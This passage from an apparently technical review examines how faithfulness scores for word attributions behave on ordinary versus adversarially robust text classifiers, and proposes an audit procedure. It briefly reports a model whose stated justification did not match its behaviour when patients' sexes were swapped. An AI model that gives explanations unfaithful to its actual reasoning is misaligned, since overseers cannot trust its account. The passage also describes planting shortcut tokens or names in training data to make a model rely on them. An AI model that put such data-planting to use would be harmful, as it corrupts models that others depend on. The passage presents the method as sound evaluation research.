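Removing words differently may help a little. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, including deleting the words, setting their embeddings to zero and hiding them from the attention mechanism. Some produced less unfamiliar texts than others, but changing the training worked much better. The removal method can also affect comparisons within one model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value.

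### Normalised AOPC

Even if masked texts were perfectly familiar, AOPC would still depend on how a model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues, whose two linear models showed that relying on fewer inputs raises the score, also built a pair of non-linear models with four inputs. In one, an input pair counts if either member is present. In the other, it counts only if both are:

$$f_{\text{OR}}(x) = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4) \qquad f_{\text{AND}}(x) = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

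Both models output 1.0 when all four inputs are present. The table shows how far the output has dropped after each removal, for the most damaging removal order and the least damaging one.

| Inputs removed | OR: most damaging | OR: least damaging | AND: most damaging | AND: least damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
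| AOPC | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The best possible order for the OR model scores 0.6, lower than the worst possible order for the AND model, which scores 0.65. A researcher who compared the two models' scores would conclude that the OR model has worse explanations, whatever the explanations were. Unlike the AND model, the OR model tolerates the loss of any single input, as a model trained against deletions should.

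Real classifiers differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could reach was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

Normalised AOPC rescales the score between the two limits for that model and text:

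$$\text{NAOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{\text{AOPC}(f, x, r) - \text{lower}(f, x)}{\text{upper}(f, x) - \text{lower}(f, x)}$$

This is the form in the paper's algorithm. The paper's printed equation instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means that the attribution gives the most damaging order, and a normalised sufficiency of 0 means that it gives the least damaging one.

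Edin and colleagues search for the upper and lower limits. They try every possible order only on very short texts, because a text of 12 words already has about 479 million orders. For longer texts, they run beam search once for each limit, keeping the $B$ most promising partial orders. The number of model runs grows with $BN^2$ for a text of $N$ words.

A beam of five was enough for most datasets. With that beam, BERT took about one minute on a data-centre GPU for a text of 100 words and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Scoring 200 texts of the longer length would therefore take about 33 hours per model. AG News needed a beam of 1,000, perhaps because the models' outputs change only when several words are removed together.

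Edin and colleagues tested twelve public classifiers with eight attribution methods. They ranked the models and the methods by ordinary and normalised AOPC, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
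| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising the scores hardly changed how attribution methods ranked within a model, but it often changed how the models ranked against each other, especially by sufficiency. The low figure for AG News is uncertain because only three of the twelve classifiers were trained on that dataset. On the three review datasets, normalising changed the models' comprehensiveness rankings only moderately.

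Differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of attribution methods less well, such as that words contribute independently.

They also question the comparisons between models in eleven studies, including REGEX, which they list as an example of training for robustness. Yoo and Qi's AOPC comparison of A2T is open to the same objection, though it isn't on the list. But none of the twelve classifiers was adversarially trained, so it is unknown whether the gains from REGEX or A2T would remain after normalisation. Studies have continued to compare models using the original scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency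 to study how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations.

Of the proposed fixes, normalised AOPC comes closest to making ordinary and robust models comparable. It would have helped with the toxicity classifiers of Crothers and colleagues, for example. If masking any word changes a robust model's output, even the least damaging masking order scores high, and normalising removes the effect common to all orders.

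It has three weaknesses for this purpose:

- The gap between the limits can be tiny. In the earlier example of a classifier that weights five words equally, every order gets the same score, so the formula divides zero by zero. A robust model that spreads its reliance over many words would come close to this, and small amounts of noise would then produce large changes in the normalised score.
- The search can miss the true limits. If robust models have more redundancy, they may need a larger beam than ordinary ones, and using the same small beam for both would bias the comparison.
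- The limits still come from masked texts. The most damaging order may exploit a strange reaction to blanks that has nothing to do with how the model classifies real texts, and a good attribution would then score badly for not finding it.

GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with the token that marks the end of a text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were then similar, which suggests that the replacement token itself changed the model's output, rather than the loss of particular words. Many current language models are of the same general type as GPT-2 and would need a better replacement.

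### Training models on masked texts

Hase and colleagues propose including masked texts in training so that they resemble what the model was trained on. For every training text, their method adds a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same label. They call this Counterfactual Training, but it is unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name. The method lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets and drastically changed the explanation scores.

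Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed this further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Models like RoBERTa are pretrained on texts with about 12 or 15 percent of the tokens masked, and they may lose the ability to handle the mask token when they are fine-tuned on a task. Calculating faithfulness scores can involve masking any share of a text, up to all of it. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask a random 0 to 100 percent of each text in half of every training batch and leave the other half intact.

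A statistical test then checks whether the masked texts are familiar to the model by comparing its internal values for each text with those for randomly masked validation texts. The test can detect unfamiliar texts but can't prove that a text is familiar. The faithfulness score comes from masking the most important tokens, recomputing the attribution on the rest, and repeating until every token is masked. An attribution counts as faithful only if this masking hurts the model's performance more than masking the same number of random tokens.

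Recomputing the attribution matters when words are redundant, because "warm" may seem unimportant until "funny" has gone.

Madsen and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 datasets and nine attribution methods. Methods that mask words to measure their importance generally beat gradient-based methods, probably because the model had also become familiar with the masked texts they use. Some gradient-based methods also became more faithful, which Madsen and colleagues credit to the robustness from the masked training. This is a further sign that some forms of robustness can make attributions more faithful, although the training changed the model's response to the test as well as the explanation.

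An older approach masks the words marked as important by the explanation throughout the training data, then trains a new model on what is left. It takes much more computation, and it measures the new model instead of the original.

To compare an ordinary model with a robust one in this way, a researcher would have to add masked training to both. The comparison would then be between masked training alone and masked training plus adversarial training, but the models in use may have had neither. Masked training also rewards a model for predicting the class from whatever words remain, so it could lead both models to rely on more words and hide a difference that adversarial training would otherwise have made. The upper and lower limits of AOPC would still differ between the two models, so the scores would still need normalising.

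### Diagnosticity

Scores for the same explanation often contradict each other. In an example from Chan and colleagues, four methods explain why a classifier labeled "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. LIME ranks first when scored by how many words must be removed before the predicted class changes, but last when scored by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that conflicts between infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness remain an open problem.

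Chan and colleagues suggest judging a score by its diagnosticity, which is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the score $F$ ranks $u$ higher. Nobody knows which real explanation is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues pair explanations from LIME, gradients and similar methods with random word scores and assume that the random ones are less faithful.

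For BERT, comprehensiveness ranked the real explanation above a random one in 76.7 percent of cases on average, and sufficiency did in 73.6 percent. The share of words removed before the class changes, which is one minus fidelity, ranked the real explanation higher in 67.6 percent. Testing only whether removing the top word changes the class ranked it higher in 8.1 percent, mostly because removing either explanation's top word left the class unchanged, so the two tied. Fidelity, the score used in the largest study of adversarially trained text classifiers, therefore distinguishes real explanations from random ones less reliably than comprehensiveness does.

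The method relies on real attributions scoring better than random ones, which they don't always do. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) explained BERT's classifications of news items and found that random word scores had a better (lower) sufficiency than gradient × input, at 0.269 compared with 0.281.

Diagnosticity compares two explanations of the same prediction, so it can't show whether one model has more faithful explanations than another. It could still show that a score doesn't work for a robust model. If real explanations scored higher than random ones on comprehensiveness 77 percent of the time for the ordinary model but only 52 percent for the robust one, comprehensiveness values for the robust model would mean little.

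### Soft removal

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set a random part of each word's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. For a word with attribution score $a_i$, scaled between 0 and 1, soft comprehensiveness keeps each number in the embedding with probability $1 - a_i$, and soft sufficiency keeps it with probability $a_i$. Soft comprehensiveness therefore removes the most from important words, while soft sufficiency removes the least from them, and few words disappear completely.

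Soft removal raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462, across four datasets and five attribution methods. Random guessing would score 0.5. Chan and colleagues measured much higher diagnosticity for the ordinary scores. The choice of attribution methods may explain part of the gap, because Zhao and Aletras include gradient × input and DeepLift, which did little better than random word scores for BERT in some of Yin and colleagues' tests.

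Soft removal has another problem when some models rely on more words than others. The amount of text it erases depends on the sum of the attribution scores. If one word has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, it erases only that word. If every word has a score close to 1, it erases nearly all the text, and the model's confidence will collapse regardless of how the words are ranked.

For one news item in Zhao and Aletras's paper, integrated gradients gave all the words similar scores, and ordinary comprehensiveness was about the same as for random scores (0.186 and 0.194). Soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for the random scores. Zhao and Aletras see this difference as an advantage of using the whole distribution of scores, but heavier erasure could also produce it.

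They also divide each drop in confidence by the drop for an all-zero text, as Li and colleagues did for REGEX. This corrects for how far a model's confidence can fall but not for how quickly it falls. In the two-classifier example, both models end at the same probability once all the words are removed, so this scaling wouldn't change the gap between them. Soft removal alone therefore doesn't make an ordinary and a robust model comparable.

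### The smallest shift that changes the prediction

Some researchers prefer to alter important words rather than remove them. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues argue that any value used to replace a removed feature biases the score. For example, if pixels in an image are removed by turning them black, removing a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so it is scored as irrelevant. But black pixels can matter, since painting part of a black background white could turn a 1 into a 7.

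They propose to measure the smallest shift $\delta$, confined to a set $S$ of supposedly important features, that changes the prediction:

$$\epsilon_S = \min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \;\text{ and }\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

A small $\epsilon_S$ means that the attribution found features to which the model is sensitive. Yin and colleagues adapted this measure to text by shifting the embeddings of the top-ranked words. They call it sensitivity, but it differs from Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity and from Manna and Sett's adversarial sensitivity. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so they estimate it by searching for the smallest shift that changes the model's prediction, using projected gradient descent, an attack that takes small steps in the most damaging direction.

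Their second measure, stability, is the rank correlation between the original text's word ranking and the most different ranking found by swapping in a few synonyms, so higher is better. The swaps must keep the model's output score almost the same, whereas TextExplanationFooler only requires the predicted class to stay the same.

Yin and colleagues tested BERT and a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text in both directions. The table shows some of their results on SST-2. VaPGD, their own attribution method, runs a few steps of the attack and scores each word by how far its embedding moved.

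| Attribution | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: smallest shift | BERT: stability | BiLSTM: comprehensiveness | BiLSTM: smallest shift | BiLSTM: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | -0.343 | 0.162 | 5.394 | -0.316 |
| Plain gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.196 | 3.448 | 0.860 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.609 | 4.367 | 0.563 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.606 | 4.500 | 0.767 |
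| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.229 | 3.420 | 0.875 |

LIME has the highest comprehensiveness for both models, and VaPGD scores best on the two new measures. VaPGD does well on the smallest-shift measure partly because both use the same kind of attack. The measures also define importance differently. If a positive review contains the word "hate", removing it hardly lowers the model's confidence, so identifying that word as important hardly raises an attribution's comprehensiveness. Shifting the word's embedding in a more negative direction might change the prediction, so identifying it can improve the attribution's smallest-shift score.

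The smallest shift is a poor measure for comparing an ordinary with a robust model, because adversarial training on embeddings aims to increase exactly this quantity. In a linear classifier with margin $m$ and weights $w_i$, it is

$$\epsilon_S = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}}$$

Doubling the margin doubles the score of every attribution. Lower scores are better here, so a more robust model gets a worse score for the same ranking. The table shows how much the scale can vary between models. Random attributions score 0.853 for BERT and 5.394 for the BiLSTM, though some of that gap may come from their different embedding sizes.

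Dividing the raw value by the value for a random ranking cancels the margin in the linear case. For VaPGD on SST-2, this gives 0.64 for BERT and 0.63 for the BiLSTM, so the sixfold gap disappears. The ratios are 0.62 and 0.63 on Yelp, and 0.56 and 0.71 on AG News. This ratio would be a better basis than the raw value for comparing an ordinary and a robust model. But it depends on how a model spreads its reliance across words, since a model that weights all words equally has a ratio of 1 for every attribution.

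Stability scores may not be directly comparable between models, even though the scale always runs from -1 to 1. The search can use any text that hardly changes the model's output, and a robust model's output stays the same for more texts. Having more texts to search could lower the robust model's stability, even if its explanations change no more than an ordinary model's for any particular text. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that low stability could come from the model or from the attribution method, and that separating the two would need further analysis.

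## Using faithfulness scores to audit a robust text classifier

Suppose a company replaces its toxicity classifier with an adversarially trained version and wants to know whether the explanations it shows to moderators are still as faithful. An auditor has both models and a set of labelled comments. Crothers and colleagues end their study with three recommendations for anyone making such a comparison:

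- Avoid methods that assume every model will respond consistently to partly masked texts.
- Take the task into account. If removing words leaves a text's true class unchanged, a model that keeps its prediction may simply be robust.
- Consider the costs of relying heavily on a few words, because robustness or fairness may matter more than deciding from as few words as possible.

Taken strictly, the advice about masked texts rules out using comprehensiveness, sufficiency or fidelity to compare two models. Crothers and colleagues accept these scores only for comparing explanations of the same model. But the company still has to decide whether to trust the new explanations, so the procedure described here uses controls to try to reduce the problem and adds a test that doesn't depend on masking. It is a proposal based on the results so far, not an established standard.

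### Choosing the question and the explanation method

When the company asks "Are the explanations still good?", it may want to know whether the attributions describe the new model as accurately as they described the old one, whether the new model depends on fewer words, or whether a small edit to a comment will change the highlighted words. Raw comprehensiveness gives some indication of how many words a model depends on, and a test of explanation consistency measures the effect of small edits. The accuracy of the attributions is the hardest to measure, and most of the steps below address it. The auditor should write down the question and the main score before computing anything, because with several scores, attacks and attribution methods to choose from, some combination will nearly always favour the new model.

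The next step is to compare attribution methods within each model, which is fairly safe because the model's response to masking is the same for every method. For the comparison to be fair, every method should still remove the same number of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets one token count for each text and applies it to all types of explanation.

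If integrated gradients work best for the ordinary model and LIME works best for the robust one, the auditor should report both methods on both models. A company that kept using integrated gradients after switching to the robust model would get worse explanations than before, but it should switch to LIME rather than abandon the robust model. The auditor should pick the best method on a separate set of texts, since picking and testing on the same texts would inflate the chosen method's score.

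### Controls, classes and repeated training

Each attribution needs two controls, the average score over several random word orders and the score of the reversed order. The reversed order takes no extra work, because its AOPC is the sufficiency score. If training raises the random-order score as much as the attribution's score, as sometimes happened with REGEX, the model now responds differently to missing words, and the explanation may not have improved.

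The auditor should also report every score separately for each predicted class. Crothers and colleagues warn that masking may affect a model's predictions of one class differently from the other. Low fidelity is the right result for harmless comments but not for toxic ones, and an average over a test set that is 90 percent harmless mostly measures the harmless comments. With each score, the auditor should report the share of texts whose prediction never flips and the class the model predicts when every word is masked.

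If possible, the auditor should train each kind of model several times with different random seeds. Three runs of each are too few for a simple test. Six models can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every robust model outscored every ordinary one, the probability of such a complete separation by chance, in either direction, would be 2/20, or 10 percent. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways, and the probability falls to about 3 percent. An auditor who has only the two finished models can still compare them, but can't attribute a difference in their scores to adversarial training.

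### An invented example of normalising

Edin and colleagues recommend normalising AOPC even when two models differ only in their random seed. All the numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity the limits are the same for every text.

| Comprehensiveness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of any word order | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average of random orders | 0.30 | 0.20 |
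| Attribution | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Highest score of any word order | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Attribution, normalised | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Random orders, normalised | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The ordinary model has the higher raw score, 0.40 against 0.25. But its normalised score is (0.40 - 0.05) / (0.80 - 0.05) = 0.47, while the robust model's is (0.25 - 0.02) / (0.30 - 0.02) = 0.82. Normalising reverses the ranking because the robust model's attribution comes close to the most damaging order possible for it.

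This result is less impressive when compared with random orders, which score 0.64 for the robust model. The attribution beats random orders by 0.18 for the robust model and by 0.13 for the ordinary model, so most of the normalised gap of 0.35 appears even when the ranking contains no information. The robust model's narrow limits also magnify noise. An error of 0.02 in the raw score changes the normalised score by 0.07 for the robust model and by 0.03 for the ordinary model.

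The auditor should also check the limits. Edin and colleagues start with a beam size of one and keep doubling it until the limits barely change twice in a row. The auditor has to do this separately for each model, but can then use the resulting limits for every attribution method. In the example, only a large search error would matter, because the ordinary model would come out ahead again only if the robust model's true upper limit were above 0.51 instead of 0.30.

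Even a reliable gap would only show that the robust model's attribution comes closer to the most damaging masking order. That order may itself depend on the model reacting oddly to blanks. The gap would also not show whether either model relies on sensible words. For example, a toxicity classifier that labelled every comment mentioning a religion as toxic could get a perfect normalised score.

### Clean texts, attacked texts and an unfamiliar attack

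The auditor should repeat these measurements on clean texts, on texts altered by the attack used in training, and on texts altered by an attack not used in training. For example, a model trained on synonym swaps could be tested on misspellings. If its explanations stay consistent under synonym swaps but not under misspellings, the model has probably learned to treat particular words alike without becoming more stable in general.

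It is better to start from the same clean texts for the robust and standard models, allow the same number of changed words, and keep the failed attacks, because successful attacks alone would give the robust model different and usually more heavily altered texts. The auditor can then report failed and successful attacks separately, since a successful attack tends to raise fidelity even if the explanation is no better.

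### Planting a cue with a known influence

Every score so far is based on how the model's output changes when the text is altered. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) instead train a model so that they know which words matter. They add artificial tokens to some of the training texts and make those tokens determine the label. A faithful attribution should then rank these tokens highest.

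Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of cue. The simplest is a single token, such as "#0" for one class and "#1" for the other. In the second, these tokens determine the class only if a third token is also present. In the third, both tokens appear and their order determines the class. The extra texts made each training set 20 percent larger. For the cues made of two tokens, they also put one token on its own into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone wouldn't reveal the class.

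Two checks show that the model uses the cue. On a test set where the cue determines every label, the model should label almost every example correctly, and a model trained without the cue should do no better than chance. BERT reached at least 99.7 percent accuracy on all nine combinations of dataset and cue, while the models trained without cues got 50 percent. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by less than one point on average.

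The main measure is precision, the share of the cue's $k$ tokens that are among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go to find the whole cue. This table shows precision for BERT and an LSTM on the film reviews in SST-2.

| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: two tokens | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: two tokens | LSTM: ordered pair |
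|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT is the worst for the LSTM on the two harder cues, so it makes sense to compare methods within each model first. The integrated gradients results in the table use a mask or unknown-word token as the baseline. With the more common baseline of zeros, precision for BERT fell to 0.29 on the single-token cue. Crothers and colleagues used a baseline of zeros in their fidelity experiments, so some of their low scores may come from a weak attribution method. But for BERT, integrated gradients with the zero baseline got exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations. This is surprising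 because the formulas differ, and an error in the experiment could explain it.

To use the test in an audit, an auditor would add the same cue to both models' training data and train one of the models adversarially. The attack must not alter the cue, because a misspelled "#0" would teach the robust model to ignore it. Each model then needs both checks, including its own control trained without the cue. If both models pass, their precision scores are directly comparable, because the correct answer is the same for both and the scores don't depend on how strongly either model reacts to blanks.

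The test is limited because it examines newly trained models, not the ones in use. A cue that determines the label perfectly is also easier to find than the mixture of evidence in a real review, so a method that finds "#0" may still do badly on sarcasm. Bastings and colleagues also restricted the test to cues made of specific words, since highlighting can't easily show a more abstract rule.

A weaker cue makes the test more realistic. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with praise and another with criticism, then trained GPT-2 to answer a prompt with "A" for negative or "B" for positive. When 0.3 percent of the training reviews contained such a name, inserting the misleading name into a test review lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1 percent, the model misclassified every review with a misleading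 name. To make both models rely on the name equally, an auditor could adjust how often it appears in training until the misleading name lowers each model's accuracy by the same amount, and then compare the attributions.

Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether word scores could separate the planted names from random ones. LIME and their own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method finds the attention heads that push the output towards one label and traces the effect of those heads back to the words. It runs the model once, compared with 3,000 times for LIME, but it needs access to the model's internals.

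### Classifiers built on large language models

Much of the procedure carries over to a large language model that is prompted to classify texts. The auditor can compare the probabilities of the label tokens, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, and should mask only the text to be classified, not the instructions. The random orders and the separate results for each class stay the same.

Comparing explanation methods within each model becomes more important. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On a hate speech dataset, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients was 0.62 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.00 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. GIM, a newer method, scored 0.64 and 0.80 on the same models. An auditor who used only integrated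 gradients would have concluded that the Qwen model could not be explained, although its comprehensiveness with GIM was the highest of all seven.

Redundancy inside the network can hide important words, as redundancy did in the review with both "funny" and "warm", and GIM corrects for this. When two positions carry the same information and one is suppressed, attention shifts to the other and the output stays the same. GIM therefore adjusts the gradients to approximate the effect of suppressing both.

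Other steps become harder. Like GPT-2, these models have no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced each removed token with the embedding of a space. They left out LIME and similar methods because of the computation required. Normalising takes even more computation. With a beam of five, a 300-token text needs about 450,000 runs of the model, so an auditor may have to limit this step to short texts. Few auditors can retrain a large model with several seeds. They can reword the prompt to see how much the results depend on wording, but this doesn't replace retraining.

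*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an attribution as faithful only if the model's training included the kind of altered input used to define the attribution. By this standard, blanking out words doesn't validate an attribution if the model never trained on blanks.

### When the explanation is the model's own text

A language model can also explain its classification in words. Instead of following a ranking, the auditor can then ask the model which word mattered most, remove it and see whether the class changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used this test on Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2. On tweets labelled by sentiment, removing the word that the smaller version of the model named changed its prediction in 12 percent of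 cases.

This low figure has the same weakness as an unnormalised AOPC. When Doi and colleagues searched for the most influential word themselves, removing it changed the prediction in only 34 percent of a sample of similar tweets. A robust model would probably have a lower maximum, so the auditor should report that maximum alongside the score.

Whoever trains a model can also influence its explanations. Doi and colleagues trained the model to name the word that their search had found to be most influential. The share of changed predictions rose from 12 to 30 percent, with no significant change in how well the model classified. The new explanations may well be more faithful, but the training could also have made predictions easier to change. Repeating the search on the trained model would help show whether it did.

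Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid removing words. They ask whether an explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer a similar question. With $A_0$ for the second model's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ for its accuracy with it, the score is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease, and the similar question describes a real patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two characteristics. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, however, an explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 justified letting four men die by a principle of not intervening, but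 intervened when the sexes were swapped.

This test suits an audit because it uses realistic inputs, but it still needs controls. One control, which serves the same purpose as a random word order, is to replace a model's explanation with one from a different model that gave the same answer. When Mayne and colleagues did this, scores that had started at about 30 to 36 percent fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply.

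The maximum score also varies, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 percent out of a possible 77.8, and Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9 out of 91.0. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 46 and 38 percent, a much larger gap than between the raw scores. Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one is also harder if the robust model gives the same answer to most similar questions. The model predicting its answers can then do well without any explanation, which leaves little room for improvement and makes the score noisy.

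Some tests of written explanations need a judge to decide whether the text acknowledges a known influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three judging methods to the same 10,276 cases and got faithfulness rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. The auditor must therefore use the same judge for both models. The comparison may still be unreliable, because the gap between judges reached 30.6 points for one model and ran in the opposite direction for two others. Scoring both models with a second judge would show whether their ranking depends on the choice of judge.

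It also helps to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that were most informative in a simple linear classifier. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations contained more words that supported its answer and fewer that contradicted it. A more accurate model could seem to give better explanations merely because it makes fewer mistakes. Patil doesn't treat agreement with the linear classifier as a direct test of faithfulness, since DeepSeek-R1 may use different evidence.

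An audit applies only to the version of the model tested. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, a 2026 study, found that quantisation, a common way to save memory by storing a model's weights with less precision, made the word scores models gave for their own predictions less faithful on average. The loss was greater for smaller models. A company that compresses its robust classifier after the audit would need to repeat the tests.
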